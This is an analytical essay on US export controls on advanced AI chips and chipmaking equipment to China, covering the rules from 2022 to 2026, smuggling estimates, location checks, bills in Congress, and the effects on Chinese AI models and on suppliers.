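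A related provision, the de minimis rule, covers foreign-made goods that contain American parts. American law normally applies once controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of the value of goods going to China. For some goods the limit is zero, so a single controlled American component makes the law apply.

American police have no authority in Taiwan, so enforcing these rules there depends on the leverage that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe. TSMC complies because it would lose far more by losing access to American tools and customers than it could earn from forbidden Chinese orders. A Chinese factory that has already lost access to the best American tools has much less reason to obey.

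### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted sales to specific companies, which it named on the Entity List. A listed company could buy through an unlisted one, and new companies appeared faster than officials could list them. The October 2022 rule closed this gap for advanced chips by requiring a licence to export them to anyone in China. It also required a licence for any American item, even a slow chip, that the seller knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size.

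The rule took effect within two weeks. Companies complained about the haste, and in its 2023 rule the Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts.

The October 2023 changes dealt with the H800 and with chips that had been reaching China through other countries. To address these shipments, the Bureau extended the licence requirement to the wider group of destinations described above. The provision on parent companies dealt with a simpler route, in which a Chinese firm bought chips through a subsidiary abroad.

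In December 2024 the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies needed to make their own AI chips. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of this memory, and until then Chinese designers could buy it freely and attach it to processors made elsewhere. The rule covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included every type then in production. The same package added more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put about 140 more companies on the Entity List.

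The next gap in the controls was at the chip factories. In late 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part that TSMC had made, apparently after another Chinese company ordered it. The Bureau responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted party confirms that it is too small to be one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau has since narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

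The most ambitious rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, to prevent Chinese companies from using third countries to get chips they could not buy directly. Eighteen close partners could buy with few restrictions. Most other countries had a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with a further allowance for data-centre companies that met security standards. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the quota. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models.

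Companies generally had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Quotas would have given buyers in India or Brazil a reason to look for another supplier.

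But the withdrawal was careless, because the diffusion rule had absorbed some of the 2023 provisions and lawyers could no longer tell which of those still applied. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used the confusion to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had been in force since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Officials formally repealed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026.

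### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Such a letter binds the company immediately, without a published rule. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which shows that officials had noticed that TPP measures neither. In July the government reversed course and promised licences, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

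That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations on 15 January. Applications to send certain chips from the United States to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other example in the rule, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit seems to have been set to include it. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is still excluded.

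The conditions are strict on paper. The seller must show that exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The total TPP of a product sent to China must not exceed half the total sent to American customers, so Nvidia could send one H200 to China for every two it had delivered in the United States. Military users must not have the chips or use them remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must carry out tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment.

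The more lenient treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This distinction is odd if the concern is what Chinese developers can do with the chips, but it makes the chips easier for American officials to count.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company could still legally rent the best Nvidia chips in somebody else's data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau concluded that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, a view it confirmed in 2014. No chip crosses a border when a programmer in Beijing sends work to a server in Johor, and whether such sales counted as exports hardly mattered in 2009.

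The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves part of the old opinion in effect and restricts the chips instead. Morrison Foerster explain that a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s or H200s at 15,824 TPP each, or about 330 B200s. Developers pre-train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold covers any serious training run.

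Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two linked buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Foreign servers containing the chips have no de minimis exemption. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. This would be awkward for training a model but workable for running one, since separate copies can answer different users.

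Because the requirement depends on what the seller knows, Chinese companies have a reason to rent through intermediaries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule therefore also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Morrison Foerster point out that the Bureau also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so companies that relied on the 2009 opinion may face trouble over past business.

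### Lithography and other tools

To slow the growth of Chinese substitutes, the United States also restricts the machines that chip factories need. The most important are ASML's lithography machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure since 2018, has never allowed an extreme-ultraviolet machine to be shipped to China. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines use a longer wavelength of light. The better ones project the light through water, and a factory can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, though this takes longer and spoils more chips.

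In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to supply American chipmaking tools to any Chinese factory making logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips beyond comparable limits. American toolmakers lost business immediately, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. CoCom had faced the same problem, and Washington spent the winter negotiating with both countries. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, without naming China. The Netherlands began requiring licences in September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines.

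The United States thought the Dutch list too short, so its October 2023 equipment rule set the de minimis limit at zero for some slightly older ASML machines going to advanced factories, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. Because these machines contain American parts, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, the company needed American permission to sell them. In September 2024 the Dutch government added those models to its own list and took back the licensing. The Bureau's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), published the same week, matched some American controls on semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing technology to those of partner countries. The December 2024 rules extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries. The United States prefers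 that its allies do the licensing, and mostly reserves the threat of its own controls for cases where they don't.

Chipmaking machines need regular adjustment, spare parts and software updates, so their makers keep some control over machines already installed, which a ban on new sales doesn't affect. The October 2022 rule barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and the American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the revision a year later as meant to limit unintended effects. Among other changes, the revision exempted individual Americans working for companies based in partner countries.

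American officials have also asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict servicing. In 2025 ASML was still servicing many machines in China, with Dutch licences for some of the parts. Ending this service would reduce Chinese output sooner than any ban on sales. But ASML would lose revenue, its engineers would no longer see what happens inside those factories, and Chinese firms would learn to maintain the machines themselves.

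### Catching diversion

Sellers do most of the policing. A company breaks the law if it ships a chip knowing that the chip will go, or is highly likely to go, to a forbidden user. The 2023 rule added five "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to ask questions. It also required sellers to print the chip's classification on the commercial invoice, so that later owners know a restriction applies. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

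The controls' weakness is that each seller sees only the next buyer. A shell company can order servers for a real data centre in Southeast Asia, and the servers can be moved elsewhere after delivery. An American indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which the company has denied, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In September 2025 the Bureau tried to make shell companies less useful by extending the Entity List's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the extension that November as part of a truce with China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

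Location checks would let a seller follow the chip after delivery. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake, so most proposals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

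distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres, and mainland China is more than twice as far away. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner, so it is difficult to make a chip seem closer than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, so the true distance is usually well below the 750-kilometre limit. The method needs trusted servers within a few hundred kilometres of where the chips are supposed to be.

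A successful location check shows that a particular key is near a particular server, which proves little if someone has extracted the key from the chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in a warehouse or behind a company firewall, and an inspector has to find out which. Location checks also can't identify the user. If a company in Shanghai remotely uses a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia, so it doesn't help enforce the remote-access rule. The checks could still make bulk smuggling much harder to hide, since thousands of chips that stop responding soon after delivery would be a strong warning. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software for locating its chips, which customers could choose to install.

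### Three bills in Congress

The rules described so far come from the executive branch, which can withdraw them as easily as it withdrew the diffusion rule. Three bills would write some of the decisions into law. All three are in the text of the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. On 9 December, The Business Times described Congress as on track to pass the measures within days. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill.

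The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Under the January 2026 rule, officials already deny such sales by default, but a president can change that default. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The November rule already requires them, but the department could repeal that rule on its own.

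The Chip Security Act would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters notify the government if a chip left its intended location or someone tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave the measure out of the defence bill, arguing that it would reinforce a perception that American products can't be trusted. The companies have an obvious interest in selling without restrictions, but their argument has some force. Tracking gives Washington more of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and foreign buyers who dislike being watched may pay a little more for chips from elsewhere.

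Under the Senate version of the MATCH Act, as Roll Call describes it, the Commerce and State departments would work with allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary countries. If an ally did not adopt the controls, the United States would apply its own to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML. McGuire said that the text in the defence bill was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies are now allowed to sell to China. The Act's supporters are counting on the Dutch to yield to American pressure, as they largely have since 2018, although West European governments resisted such pressure over the Siberian pipeline in 1982.

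### What officials said the controls were for

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first chip rule by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. In the 2023 rule, the bureau added that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. In September 2022 he said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

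That is an argument for denial, which Baldwin would judge by how much it slows the target and at what cost. Limiting the controls to a "small yard" of technologies was supposed to reduce that cost and keep allies' support, as the shorter CoCom lists did after 1954. But the yard was hard to keep small because each rule left a way around it. A rule on chips led in turn to rules on memory, factories, subsidies, third countries and rented servers.

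The Trump administration offered a different argument when it allowed H20 sales in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones. This is close to Hirschman's influence effect. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, sales raise V(in), what China earns with American chips. They also hold down V(out), what it could earn without them, because Huawei gets fewer customers and fewer programmers write software for its chips.

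This works only if Chinese buyers become dependent on American chips and Washington is willing to cut them off later. Both are doubtful. Beijing was already paying for domestic substitutes, and the on-and-off restrictions on the H20 gave Chinese companies a reason not to rely on American supply. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that Nvidia said the licences granted in May had attracted little interest. Every chip sold also adds to what Chinese developers can do, which the 2022 controls were meant to prevent.

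The stated purpose of the January 2026 rule is to keep China's computing capability and supply from overtaking those of the United States, and the cap of half of American shipments fits that aim. The rule contains little of Lutnick's argument, and in effect it brings back the older policy of staying some distance ahead, which Sullivan had rejected.

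## What the controls have done to China's AI development

The effect of the chip controls is the difference between what Chinese developers have built and what they would have built with access to the same chips as everyone else. Nobody can observe what they would have built. A strong Chinese model doesn't show that the controls failed, since developers might have built a stronger one without them. A chip shortage isn't proof that the controls worked, either. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand was surging and it lacked compute. But OpenAI, which can buy any chip Nvidia sells, staggered its release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had also run out of chips.

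Estimates of how much compute China has, and cases in which a developer changed its plans because it lacked compute, are more useful evidence of the controls' effects than a comparison of China before and after October 2022. That comparison can't isolate those effects, because too much else changed. American companies multiplied their spending on data centres, and Beijing discouraged purchases of some American chips.

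### China's share of the world's compute

Since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead. On that count Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. The count leaves out smuggled chips, which probably amount to another 3 per cent of the stock. Including them brings the two estimates fairly close together.

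The controls also made compute more expensive. China imported almost 18 billion dollars' worth of H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 720,000 H100s at 25,000 dollars each, the price implied by several smuggling cases in the report. Chinese buyers therefore paid roughly three times as much for the same training work, though the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this comparison suggests.

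Smugglers filled part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts used two methods. In the first, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two alleged schemes. They then adjusted for accusations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

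That agreement offers limited reassurance, because each interval spans about a factor of ten. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on the same work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China.

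None of these numbers covers chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. Rental contracts are private, so outsiders have little data on these chips, but developers evidently depend on them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas compute. Asian data centre operators were meanwhile approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, though a fall of that size could have other causes.

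The Moonshot estimate comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the November rule does not restrict smaller rentals, but it is the most direct indication so far of what a leading Chinese developer would do with less compute. If each new model came out as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval between releases would increase the average lag by only three months, because Moonshot's newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. Just before a release, the lag would be six months longer than it is at that point now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

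### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

China's own production will matter most in the long run. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is much slower, so Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Ascend 950DT, the better version of the current flagship, does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

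Part of the difference comes from lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines. The journal American Affairs reports that the company has been under pressure to stretch its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs. Huawei has shrunk the two pieces of silicon in each processor from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect.

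In 2026, however, Huawei is shorter of memory than of processors. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out this year, so the restriction is taking nearly two years to have its full effect. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of those will use a slower kind that suits reading a user's prompt but not writing the reply. If Huawei could get only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

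These projections depend on guesses about the plans of Chinese memory makers, but they would have to be very wrong for Huawei to come close to Nvidia's output. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed exaggerates Huawei's weakness for some purposes. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, 20,000 dollars for Huawei's 950DT and 40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips into a single system, 384 in the current version and up to 8,192 in the next, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But a larger system uses more power and breaks down more often, and chips that are far apart in it communicate slowly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7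 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How far behind the models are

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

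The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached similar figures. It found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it publishes its scores by benchmark. Estimates of the lag vary because the gap differs between benchmarks. On a public set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Private tests probably give a better idea of the gap, because developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately or not.

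Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* described the remaining gap as a couple of weeks. That estimate is probably too short, because it compares K3 with the models on the market at its release, when any developer looks strongest, and because users' preferences are a narrow measure.

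The lag has not grown steadily since 2022, which counts against the strongest claims for the controls. The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have caught up entirely without them. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because a model seven months behind is further behind when the frontier moves faster.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

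DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. Many commentators took the models as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used 512 for R1's additional training. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits and could legally sell it to China until 23 October 2023, when it says a new licence requirement took effect for its chips. DeepSeek's use of H800s therefore shows a weakness in the 2022 rule rather than a way around the current one. DeepSeek also had older A100s, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. An American official later alleged that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of restricted H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

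DeepSeek's report on V3 put the training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. News coverage often treated this as the price of building the model. The report excluded earlier research and failed experiments from the figure, which also doesn't cover buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

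The efficiency was real, however, and it is possible to see where most of it came from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight in use and each token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

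Using every weight every time would have taken eighteen times as many operations. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. That is a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is fairly ordinary for a large training run. Most of the saving therefore came from doing fewer calculations, which a developer with unlimited chips would also want. Some of the engineering did respond directly to the controls. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which helped it cope with the H800's slow links.

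Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models on its index, and the comparison is striking.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
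| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI is confident of the DeepSeek figures but labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even if the speculative figures are several times too high or too low, Chinese developers came within a few points of American models that had used ten or a hundred times as much compute. Distillation may explain part of this, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to train that model. The totals also leave out experiments, which use a great deal of compute at large American laboratories.

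The table is weaker evidence that the controls led Chinese companies to become unusually good at economising on compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b matched R1 seven months later with about the same compute, and no export rule had forced OpenAI to economise. DeepSeek also published its methods, so competitors with more chips could adopt them.

DeepSeek has described compute as its main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results, because their model designs and use of data were each about half as efficient. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to a smaller training budget, which it planned to increase.

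Chinese chips had not solved the problem by then. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Whether the controls slow China or spur it on

Supporters of the controls argue that compute matters most in the largest training runs, in research that needs many experiments, and in serving millions of users, because it is hardest to replace there. They also argue that better methods don't remove China's disadvantage, because those methods help whoever has more chips at least as much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The production estimates for 2026 support his claim about Huawei.

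Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that recent changes to the American rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54. This reduction matches the difference between the H20 and the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance. The researchers also found that the speed of Nvidia's 16-bit calculations doubles about every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the new one about two and a half. These figures reflect what the rules allow, and few H200s have actually reached China.

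Opponents reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Chinese companies took nearly 41 per cent of China's AI accelerator server market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Pan and Chen's *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026). In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end chip market in 2026. The two firms define the market differently, so the domestic share didn't necessarily double, but it is clearly rising. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to reach 12 billion dollars in 2026, up from 7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

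More customers may also improve Huawei's products. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading developers kept finding faults in it, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's software, which is still years behind. These laboratories may be unusually willing to share details of their models with Huawei, since many publish their work anyway. This is a serious argument that the controls will do more harm to American interests in the 2030s than they have so far.

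But Huawei can supply most of China's new chips while the country gets far fewer than it wants. The Washington think tank IFP made this point about a proposal to sell China Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. It argued that American sales would take few customers from Chinese companies, which can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies withhold the manufacturing equipment. IFP also expects Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips whatever Washington sells.

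The effect of the chip controls depends on the equipment controls. Restricting chips increases demand for Chinese substitutes, but the equipment controls limit how many of them factories can produce. If SMIC and the memory makers could expand freely, a ban on Nvidia's chips would mostly give Huawei customers, but as long as they can't, it mostly causes a shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese hardware is unreliable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

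China was pursuing self-reliance before the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and the following year its Made in China 2025 programme set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Unrestricted sales therefore probably wouldn't have ended the effort. But private companies hadn't given up Nvidia's better chips despite the government's targets. American restrictions gave them a commercial reason to do so, and probably made them want the expensive state project to succeed. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms reported more research at home in response to the restrictions.

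### The cost to American and allied suppliers

Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero and reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates the loss at 35 billion dollars or more a year. American rules are part of the reason, but Beijing also told data centres to use Chinese chips for at least half of their needs. The net loss is smaller if Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that supply limits Nvidia's sales more than demand does.

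Opponents of the controls worry most that companies that lose revenue will spend less on research. The best evidence that controls hurt the firms that have to obey them is a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere. It covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Together, these suppliers lost about 130 billion dollars in market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. They also broke off relations with Chinese customers the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

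The study is weaker evidence about innovation in AI chips. Lower profits can lead to less research, but the study covers many kinds of supplier, and most had no sales boom like Nvidia's to make up for their losses. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have risen faster with unrestricted sales to China, but it is hard to argue that the company lacked money for research. The loss of Chinese sales would matter much more if demand elsewhere slumped.

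Toolmakers have so far lost less than they feared. The three largest American toolmakers took nearly 19 billion dollars in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. China provided 29 per cent of ASML's revenue that year, up from about 14 per cent in 2022, and more than 40 per cent of the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker. Chinese factories bought the machines they were still allowed to buy, in some cases probably because they feared losing access to those too. The sales protected the suppliers' research budgets and gave Chinese factories equipment for making substitutes. Tighter equipment controls would reverse both effects.

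### Judging the controls by their aims

The controls have been least effective at denying chips to the Chinese military, the first purpose American officials gave for them. An army needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of users. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000, and smugglers had probably brought more than 300 times that much compute into China by the end of 2025. China makes and smuggles hundreds of thousands of chips, so a military laboratory with government backing should be able to get a few thousand. The controls can't reliably prevent this, though they may still raise the laboratory's costs and keep it from training on the largest scale.

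The controls have probably slowed frontier training in China, by months rather than years. DeepSeek's statements, the failed R2 run and Moonshot's forecast all suggest that Chinese developers would train larger models, or release them sooner, if they had more chips. Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage with better methods, distillation and rented compute. Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.5 missed its planned November 2026 release, and The Business Times reported that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The new limits on overseas compute could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says performs like models three or four times as large.

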